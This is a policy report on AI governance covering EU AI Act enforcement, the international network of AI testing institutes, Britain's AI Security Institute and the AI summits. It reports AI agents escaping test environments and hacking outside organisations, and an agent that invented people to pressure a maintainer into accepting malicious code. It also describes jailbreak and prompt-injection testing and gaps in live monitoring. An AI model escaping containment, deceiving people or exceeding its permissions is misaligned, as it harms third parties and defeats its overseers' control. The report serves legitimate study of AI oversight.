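Security incidents that summer gave the questions some urgency. OpenAI disclosed in July that an agent running on two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and broken into three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that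 this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with actual incidents.

Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no formal case against either company.

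The case for applying the AI Act to the two incidents may not be strong, because the Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers argue that this puts them outside the Act's reach, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's drafters meant planned trials by that phrase, which would hardly include an escape. The outcome could depend largely on whether the models involved were already on sale in Europe, which the Commission has declined to discuss.

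Staffing is the other constraint. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 people, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. These two teams, the closest to this work, total 72 people, fewer than three per member state. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, argues that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right, because there are few enough of them for a team this size to know well.

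The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as machinery to August 2028. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

### Smaller members inside the system

National governments have little to do with enforcing the model rules, because the Act gives that job to the AI Office. Many have been slow to carry out the duties they do have. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point for supervising AI products. These delays weaken the rules for hospitals and employers much more than the rules for OpenAI.

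Small member states get more influence through experts. The Act's Scientific Panel has 60 independent members who advise the AI Office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. Every member state has at least one national on the panel, and no country may have more than three. The European Commission's list shows that Belgium and Sweden have three each, the same as Germany and France, while Malta, Cyprus and Luxembourg have one. An Irish researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chairs the panel, and a Belgian, Nicolas Moës, is his deputy.

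The panel has already taken up the summer's incidents. On 9 October it held a special meeting on models that escape control, on whether people can still monitor what models do, and on AI that improves itself. Virkkunen opened it by describing the AI Office's requests to developers, including questions about whether their test environments can contain a model. Five days later she described the enforcement drive publicly in Dublin. Crediting Ireland or Belgium with any of this would go too far, because the experts serve in a personal capacity and the Commission had sent its first requests before the meeting. But a country like Malta, which could never staff a frontier testing institute, has a national on the panel that gives Europe's regulator technical advice, and Malta's authorities can call on the panel when they need help.

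This arrangement also deals with free-riding better than a voluntary coalition would. Members fund the AI Office through the EU budget, much as NATO members fund common projects through negotiated shares, so no EU member can benefit from enforcement without contributing.

### Whether European rules change models elsewhere

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad when companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. The usual example is the EU's 2016 privacy law, which led companies to rebuild how they collected and stored data. They then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries.

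Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Christoph, which argues that AI will go differently because a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. It can give European customers full risk assessments and others the minimum, at little extra cost, because the expensive part, building the model, is already done. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where rules on reducing risk might eventually force changes to the model itself. Schwab and colleagues take the counterargument from a 2025 paper by Iradukunda, which argues that the Code's safety measures already apply to the model itself. Separate versions for each market would cost too much, so signatories will apply the same measures everywhere.

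Each argument is right about some of the duties. A developer tests a model for weapons knowledge once, and the result applies everywhere. Protection against theft is even harder to vary by country, because a thief who steals the model in California has also stolen the version Europeans use. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the model itself. But companies also rely on separate filters that check what goes in and out, and they could run those differently by country, just as they could monitor European users more closely than others. Documents are the easiest to vary. A developer can also stay out of the EU market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld its Llama models that handle images, blaming unpredictable regulation.

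Even when a company also applies a measure outside the EU, it is still hard to tell whether it would have taken that measure without the EU's rules. The obvious comparison is California's Senate Bill 53, which has applied to several of the same companies since January 2026.

| | EU rules for models with systemic risk | California's Senate Bill 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10^25 operations, plus any the Commission designates | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
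| Safety framework | Signatories of the Code write one and give it to the AI Office | Large developers publish one and must follow it |
| Testing | The Act requires it; the Code expects outside testers, with exceptions | Large developers disclose their assessments and how far outsiders took part |
| Serious incidents | Report to the AI Office without undue delay; the Code sets two to fifteen days | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
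| Official powers | Demand documents and model access, order changes, withdraw or recall | The attorney general can sue |
| Largest penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

California alone would have produced the published frameworks and some of the incident reports. Europe adds a lower threshold, officials who can insist on examining a model, and penalties large enough to matter to a big company, which is a substantial difference on paper.

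The evidence of changed conduct is weaker. The best example is the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI reported to the EU under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. California's law might not have required a report, since it makes a loss of control reportable only if somebody is killed or injured, though it also covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. Because OpenAI also disclosed the hack publicly, the duty to notify probably changed what officials could ask next more than what they knew.

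The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office are a second example, since California's law would not have led the companies to send them to Brussels. A third example is more doubtful. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model before the Commission could demand access to anything. The approaching deadline may have prompted the offer, or Anthropic may simply have wanted European goodwill.

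All these changes concern what companies tell regulators, and in that area the Brussels effect on frontier models looks real so far. There is no comparable evidence that the Act has led a developer to train a model differently, delay a release or strengthen a safeguard, though a company that did so quietly would leave little trace.

### The survey of twenty jurisdictions

EU rules can also spread when other governments copy them, and the best available evidence on this comes from Schwab and colleagues. They studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, France and Germany. They chose the sample to cover nine regions and the languages their team could read, then scored each jurisdiction on matters such as economic weight and computing infrastructure to check that the sample covered a wide range. Kenya scored lowest and France highest. The sample is not random, and they warn against generalising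 from it.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills, using AI tools to help extract provisions. They included an instrument if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, or dealt with risks specific to such models. The team sorted the relevant provisions into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibitions, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a gap only after a full search, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The review left out companies' voluntary promises, as well as defence and national security, which the AI Act also exempts. It also excluded the Council of Europe's AI convention because it deals with AI in general.

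Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 percent of all provisions were in binding law. That share includes the EU's provisions, so the share for the other jurisdictions is presumably lower. Governments had mostly written guidance and strategies, or set up bodies to study models without requiring anything of the companies that build them. Eleven jurisdictions had some kind of evaluation body, but only the European AI Office could act on its findings.

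The detailed count shows that South Korea is the one exception to the claim that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Of 136 provisions on testing, six were binding, and two of those, Article 55 of the AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework law on AI, applied to the company that built the model. The EU is the only jurisdiction surveyed that legally requires developers to report serious incidents.

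The method favours the EU somewhat. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they built their categories partly from the AI Act, so the Act was likely to match them well. They recorded what the rules require but could not observe whether anyone follows them. An expert told them that companies in Japan treat ministry guidance almost as an order, which the 22 percent figure cannot reflect.

Still, the survey suggests that few governments have copied Europe's model rules. Several adopted its category of high-risk uses, but none adopted by name its separate category for general-purpose models. South Korea came closest, with its own computing threshold, but it wrote its law on its own initiative. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would require developers to carry out tests, but none has passed. Chile's bill follows the AI Act closely, and two Chilean experts did not expect it to advance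 in its present form. If European rules do change how developers behave worldwide, it will be through the companies' own decisions, which depend on whether they believe Brussels will enforce the rules.

### Would enforcement survive American opposition?

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, doubts that the EU's rules would hold up politically. If a rule becomes a real burden, he expects the developer to use its own economic weight and call on the American government to get around it. That would leave the information companies have to provide, and he is unsure that this adds enough to California's law to justify the effort Europe put in. He does rate the Code's safety chapter highly as a way of putting the rules into practice. He also accepts the mechanism behind the Brussels effect, because he thinks it infeasible to develop wholly separate AI products for one market.

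Leicht also argues that rules that reach companies abroad work best when officials settle them quietly, before politicians take an interest. The EU's privacy law had years to become routine in that way, but AI is already a matter of national prestige, and the US government watches closely when foreigners regulate American technology companies. Leicht does not think a change of president would help much, since a Democratic administration would be no keener to invite European regulation.

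The EU has come under American pressure over its technology rules. In July 2026, after Brussels announced a fine of €890 million on Google under its competition rules for large digital platforms, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay heavily. The Trump administration had already objected to the AI Act in 2025. That year the industry group CCIA called for the law to be postponed, and Virkkunen herself suggested delaying parts of it if the supporting standards were not ready, as Dataconomy reported.

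The EU's choice of which rules to delay does not fit Leicht's account very well. It postponed the rules on high-risk uses, which fall on thousands of companies, many of them European, but not the rules on models, which fall hardest on a few American developers. If fear of Washington had driven the choice, the EU should have delayed the model rules instead. The reason may be that the model rules were ready and the big companies had already signed up to the Code, while the standards for high-risk uses were late. The Google fine, imposed under a law that has applied only since 2023, also shows that the Commission will penalise an American giant at the risk of a threat in return.

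Campaigners draw the opposite conclusion from the same pressure. Before August, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve", arguing that nobody takes a regime seriously if it never imposes penalties. Touzet expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Her argument about what the Commission should do is compatible with Leicht's prediction of what it will do.

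So far the Commission has asked for information, which demands little of developers and which Leicht never said was impossible. His prediction concerns fines, ordered changes and recalls, and is still untested. An investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic would be the first test, but it may not be conclusive. The research exemption gives the Commission a respectable legal reason to drop the case, and if it did, outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether it had acted for legal reasons or because the Americans had persuaded it.

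## The network of AI safety institutes

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to let officials test its models. Most other governments need the developer's permission, and few employ people who could run the tests. Since 2024 a group of governments has tried to build this expertise together through a network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks.

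The network grew out of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. It first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but did not become members, while Kenya joined without signing it. China is not a member. The United States is the only member with several frontier developers, so the network also gives the others a regular chance to discuss testing with Washington.

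### Dropping the word "safety"

In December 2025, members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government said the new name reflected the network's evolving priorities. The trade news service MLex emphasized the dropped word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Two leading members had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

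The new name describes the work fairly well, because members' joint exercises had always focused on how to test models. The change probably also made it easier for Washington to stay in the network. The American center belongs to NIST, the federal standards agency, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that American participation aims for practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It is not clear whether the Americans asked for the new name, but "safety" fit poorly with those aims, and the other members would have lost far more from an American departure than from the renaming.

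As coordinator, Britain has some control over the agenda. It led the drafting of the network's first guidance in 2026, although much of the content came from an American draft.

### Three rounds of joint testing

Members have run three joint exercises. In October and November 2024, testers from the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and met weekly to compare results. They wanted to know whether three teams would get the same score, so it didn't matter that leading models already scored near the top on one of the tests, a set of school maths problems.

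The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives different first results for the same model: 89.9 percent from Singapore, 94.8 percent from Britain and 96.4 percent from the United States. The teams then read each other's code and the model's transcripts. They traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much they let the model write before cutting it off. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

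One reading test included questions that the passage didn't answer, so it also measured whether the model made things up. The British team scored the model at 73.3, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the American team at 82.7, a gap that no correction could close. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two had used basic ones. All three scores are valid, but they measure different things. The British score shows how the model performs with plain instructions, and the American score shows how well it can perform when testers work to improve its results, which they call capability elicitation. A government worried about misuse needs the higher score, because a determined attacker will also work to improve the model's results.

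Only the American team tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, and members concluded that native speakers could help them design fairer tests.

Singapore led the next exercise, on languages, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) lists Japan and Britain beside it. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, along with "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards). A third model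 judged whether each response was acceptable, and people from the institutes then checked its judgements.

Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though generally within 10 to 15 percent of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave some of the harmful instructions. A checker that looked only for the warning would have counted these responses as refusals.

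Vij and colleagues describe the exercise's weaknesses at length. Literal translation left English names in non-English sentences. Most languages had few annotators, and some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The results come from a single run per language. Vij and colleagues also did not reveal which results belonged to which model. That is reasonable in a study of methods, but a hospital in Nairobi choosing between the two models could not have used the findings.

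The largest exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, meaning models that use tools and carry out tasks by themselves. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports in full. The testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages and simulated the tools to prevent real harm. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent but involved a file or web page with hidden instructions to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The rest were innocent but vague, such as a request to email someone when several contacts shared the same name.

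The better model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average, and the other passed 23 percent. Seah and colleagues suggest that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots, since the highest pass rate in the language exercise had been about 99 percent. But these pass rates don't measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or, on the vague tasks, if it couldn't get its tools to work. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the innocent tasks.

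The sample was also small. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

Two other models acted as judges, and they disagreed with the human annotators about 23 and 28 percent of the time, usually by being too lenient. In one task the user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. Tools also failed when a translator changed a name in a task but not in the tool that had to look it up. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation.

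Britain led the cyberattack part of the joint testing exercise. According to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models through public hacking tests and varied the settings to see which ones affected the results. One model got worse as the testers made its output more random, while the other hardly changed. Faults in the simulated computers affected between 13 and 40 percent of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

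Smaller members did much of the work in these exercises. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and helped analyse the hacking transcripts. South Korea ran its own experiments on model size and found that larger models were generally safer, with one exception. France tested different instructions for the judges. The two later reports do not list the United States among the participants.

### What members agreed in 2026

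The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement that the network's members published in February 2026. Few scientists would object to them. Members agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, publish enough detail for others to repeat the test, check transcripts for errors and state how uncertain their results are. Evaluators should also write their main findings so that non-specialists can follow them, and consider more than one language and culture.

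Fuller guidance followed in July, when members met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators, such as firms that test models for businesses and governments. One rule addresses the problem behind the pilot's reading scores. Evaluators may improve their instructions to get a model's best performance, but they should do this on one set of questions and report results on another. Using the same questions for both fits the instructions to the quirks of those questions and makes the score too high. The suggested starting point is two to five questions for exploring, 70 to 80 percent of the total for tuning and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score.

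The guidance also advises evaluators to check AI judges against human judgements on a sample of answers, to start with small runs that catch bugs, and to keep full logs that record every setting. In their own exercises, members had run into all the problems these steps address.

The guidance covers only automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of a model's tendency to misbehave, and experiments on how much a model helps a person do harm. These omitted tests matter most for assessing serious misuse and loss of control. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results. Members chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to start with them, and the members plan to cover agents next.

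They also left five questions open in February, having not agreed on them: whether a test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to test first when money is short, what to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it. Canada, France, Singapore and the EU's AI Office then each published an essay on one of them. On what to test first, France proposed starting from the decision the test will inform, running a cheap test, and testing further only if it finds a warning sign, according to the summary in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

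So smaller members have written much of the discussion of open questions, while the points already agreed draw more on American work. The July guidance builds mainly on NIST's draft guide to automated testing, and NIST had already said in February that the consensus reflected many of the American center's efforts. Most of the agreed content would therefore probably exist without the network, though perhaps without the backing of ten governments.

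### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has by far the best-documented testing capacity of any member. The AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in annual funding and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Its technical staff alone outnumber the European AI Office's regulation and safety teams combined. Its leaders include former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

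Developers voluntarily let Britain's institute test leading models before release. They probably agree partly for the goodwill and partly because the institute offers expertise they would struggle to hire, especially on threats that governments know more about than companies do. In some tests they also switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, so the institute can see what the underlying model can do. This access gives Britain much more insight than an ordinary customer has, but a developer can withdraw it at any time.

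The best-known result concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but considered too powerful for general release. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that the AI Security Institute had early access. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thought would take a human about 20 hours. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

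The institute limited this result to small, poorly protected systems because its simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, of an industrial plant. About a month later, a newer version completed the company attack six times out of ten and the industrial one three times, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

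The institute has had to revise its estimates of progress quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. The first rate amounts to a nearly threefold gain in a year, and the second to an almost sixfold gain. The newest models then improved faster than the second estimate too.

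### Agents acting without permission

In late July 2026, AI agents in a test run by the AI Security Institute took actions against real people and organisations. The institute was comparing two simulated networks and ran seven models through 122 attempts, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 such actions across ten attempts, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

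In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it seems to have done so to finish its task.

The rate of ten attempts in 122, about 8 percent, is a poor guide to how often agents behave this way. Most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, because agents in later attempts found and reused what an earlier one had left behind. Mistakes in the instructions had also led some agents to believe that the task was impossible by legitimate means, though others misbehaved when the instructions were correct. The institute can't yet tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

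The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. The institute discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and staff contained it within about an hour. The institute had no live monitoring of the test and admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It has promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, and plans an outside review by METR, an independent evaluation group. The institute published its account on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026).

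Publishing this helped other members, who can copy the precautions without having the accident. But if a team of this size missed the behaviour for up to three days, an institute with a handful of testers could easily miss it altogether, so smaller members have good reason not to run the most dangerous tests alone.

### Whether testing has changed a release

The institute's stated purpose includes supporting companies' safety decisions. It also recommends ways to reduce risks, according to a parliamentary answer by the minister Kanishka Narayan, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This does not establish whether any developer has delayed or withheld a model because of the institute's findings.

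Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for a release decision that an institute influenced, but there is no public evidence that it did. Anthropic had already decided on the restriction when it announced the model, and the institute published its results afterwards. The institute had early access, so it could have influenced the decision privately, but Anthropic's own tests would have given the company reason enough to restrict the model.

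The case for an effect on safeguards is stronger. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each said that British and American government testers had found weaknesses in their safeguards, and reported fixing them. The companies had an interest in looking cooperative, and their own staff might have found the same weaknesses later. Still, a company gains little by admitting that outsiders found weaknesses in its product, and the fixes came after the testers reported the problems.

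On present evidence, Britain has influenced developers' conduct by prompting repairs. There is no public evidence that the joint exercises had a similar effect. They used open or anonymous models and aimed to improve the tests themselves.

### What members pay

The 1966 theory of alliances predicts that larger members will spend a larger share of their income on a common good. Five members of the network have published figures that allow a rough check. The table shows each one's annual commitment as a share of its 2024 GDP, with both figures in its own currency so that exchange rates don't affect the comparison.

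| Member | Published commitment | Rough amount per year | Per million of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66 million a year | £66 million | £23 |
| Singapore | S$50 million in 2022, for the university centre that became the institute | S$10 million, if spread over five years | S$14 |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years, from 2024 | C$10 million | C$3.20 |
| Australia | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 | A$7.5 million, if spread over four years | A$2.80 |
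| United States | $10 million from Congress in 2024 | $10 million | $0.34 |

Only Britain's figure is a current annual budget, and it excludes spending on public computing. The American figure is two years old and excludes NIST's other staff and any testing by defence and intelligence agencies. Singapore's figure includes money for research on privacy technology. Japan, Kenya and South Korea are missing because reliable annual figures are not available. France's institute coordinates existing public bodies, so their budgets cover most of its cost. The EU's AI Office spends much of its money on enforcing the law.

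The ranking doesn't fit the theory well. The five countries make ten pairs, and the larger economy spends the larger share in only four of them. Without the United States, the larger economy spends the larger share in four of six pairs, which is weak support for the theory. Canada's and Australia's shares are too close to rank with confidence. Britain spends about seven times as large a share of GDP as Canada, a gap probably too wide for accounting differences to explain.

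The theory could still hold if Britain values AI testing more than the United States does, but the only evidence for that is Britain's spending, so the argument is circular. Private benefits are a better explanation, since the spending also buys Britain experienced officials, a leading role abroad and access to unreleased models. The United States has less need to pay for insight into companies it can deal with at home, and those companies do a lot of testing themselves.

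Australia and Canada may still be free-riding, but more on Britain than on the United States. That could be a sensible division of labour if Britain shares what it learns. Budgets also leave out members' in-kind contributions. Kenya's share of the work on Kiswahili would hardly show up in spending figures, but Britain would have found it difficult to replace.

### What Britain and the United States can share

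Testing methods are easy to share. Britain gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and Singapore gives away a similar program called Moonshot. Any member can use them on publicly available models. Test results are harder to share, and access to other models is hardest because developers control it.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and the developer. The public would learn how a test worked and how reliable it was. Trusted bodies, including the network's members, could also see methods for getting round a model's safeguards. The developer would get the full list of weaknesses so it could fix them.

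The Canadian institute also explains what testers should withhold. Some test questions about biological weapons or hacking contain the information that the tests are meant to keep from people who would misuse it. Attackers could use a published list of jailbreaks. Once test questions are public, developers may also train their next models on them, knowingly or not, which would make the scores unreliable. Even among governments, the institute would limit the most sensitive material to those with a legitimate need for it.

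Britain and the United States probably have other reasons to limit what they share. Developers show the British institute unreleased products in confidence, and they might stop if details reached the nine other members, some of which have their own companies to promote, as France does with Mistral. The EU's AI Office also regulates the developers and can fine them, so a company that expects its test results to reach the office has reason to show the British institute less. Both governments would also treat some findings about cyberattacks as intelligence. They can have these concerns and still be acting in good faith, but a member such as Australia is left dependent on what others choose to pass on.

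More money would not fully solve the problem, but low-budget tests can make models look less capable than they are, according to a warning from the British institute reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). In the joint cyber exercise, each attempt had a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Doubling it brought almost no extra successes. For Mythos Preview, the institute allowed 100 million tokens, forty times as many, and the model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit. A small institute that followed the 2025 result too literally would stop testing a strong model long before it had shown what it could do. The exercise's organisers warned that stronger models might behave differently.

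Smaller members with limited funds would therefore do better to concentrate on tests that Britain is badly placed to run, especially tests in their own languages, or to send staff to work in London. They would learn little from ten cheap versions of the same hacking test, and might be wrongly reassured.

### Methods without the power to use them

A sceptic could accept that the network's work is competent and still think it hardly matters. No member has to follow the guidance, and no developer has to pass a test. Of the testing bodies in Schwab and colleagues' survey, only the European AI Office could act on its findings. The network has also put off agreement on AI agents, the systems that caused the worst incidents of 2026. The government with the most authority over developers did not take part in two of the three exercises.

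Shared testing methods matter to regulators with enforcement power. Suppose the European Commission ordered a developer to change a model because officials had measured its reading score at 83, but the developer's own test gave 73. Those are roughly the American and British results for the same model in the pilot. The developer could easily challenge the order unless everyone had agreed beforehand how to run the test. The EU's code of practice already expects developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the network's guidance refers to that requirement. Since the AI Office belongs to the network and enforces the AI Act, it can use the shared methods directly in its own work.

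How much the smaller members added is less certain. Britain and the United States could have written most of the guidance themselves, but would have found it harder to discover that models responding in Telugu or Kiswahili may give a warning and then part of the dangerous answer. That finding relied on the institutes that supplied speakers of those languages, and it is the clearest case in the network's record of something that probably would not have happened without them. It is not known whether developers have fixed the problem, because the models tested were old by the time the full report appeared and their results were anonymous.

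The members' next guidance, on agents, could be more useful to the EU's AI Office than anything they have agreed so far. The AI Office has already asked developers whether their test environments can contain a model, but neither the Commission nor the companies have an agreed standard for adequate containment. Britain recently experienced inadequate containment first-hand.

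## AI summits, declarations and the international scientific report

Several of the bodies and documents that governments now rely on for AI safety, including the network of AI safety institutes, came out of a series of international summits that began in 2023. The hosts have been Britain, South Korea, France and India, none of which has a frontier developer of its own if Google DeepMind counts as American. A host chooses the theme and the guest list, and its officials usually write the first draft of the declaration. Hosting therefore lets a middle power shape what dozens of governments discuss that year, though the four hosts have used that power very differently.

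### How the agenda changed with the host

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had said he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of AI safety regulation, and he kept the agenda mostly to misuse and loss of control. According to Total Telecom, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) quotes its warning of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm". No later summit declaration that both the United States and China signed has been as blunt.

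South Korea, which has AI companies including Naver and Samsung, co-hosted the second summit with Britain in May 2024. The Seoul Declaration put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU as signatories. China did not sign, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy.

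France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted to use it to promote French companies and attract investment. About sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration calling for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, sustainable and safe. The United States refused to sign, and Vice President JD Vance said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as Axios (2025) reported. Britain also refused, complaining that the text was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*.

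According to an article in The Straits Times, the French set the summit's overall tone, but American pressure pushed talk of risk into side meetings. The timing suggests France played a larger role. It had chosen the summit's name and themes in 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, and had opposed binding rules for model developers as early as 2023. American pressure probably explains the missing signature better than it explains the agenda.

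India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It wanted to present itself as a counterweight to the United States and China, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), and to shift attention from AI's hazards to spreading its benefits. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations backed the declaration. The United States, China and Russia all signed, according to ThePrint (2026). The text contains voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments. It has the widest support of any agreement in the series but is one of the least demanding, and Washington probably would not have signed a stricter one.

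Natorski finds that international texts on AI nearly always pair opportunities with risks, as the Bletchley Declaration did. This helps explain how the emphasis could move so far without any government disowning what it had signed, since a later host can give more space to opportunity while keeping a sentence about safety.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities, prosperity for all and safe, responsible use. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. It also wants to promote the country as a research hub, with human rights as one focus, according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025). ICTjournal's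 *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the organising budget at nearly six million francs, which is cheap for a chance to set the agenda. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul summit's most concrete result was a set of company pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed them on the opening day, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu AI from China and two companies from the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later.

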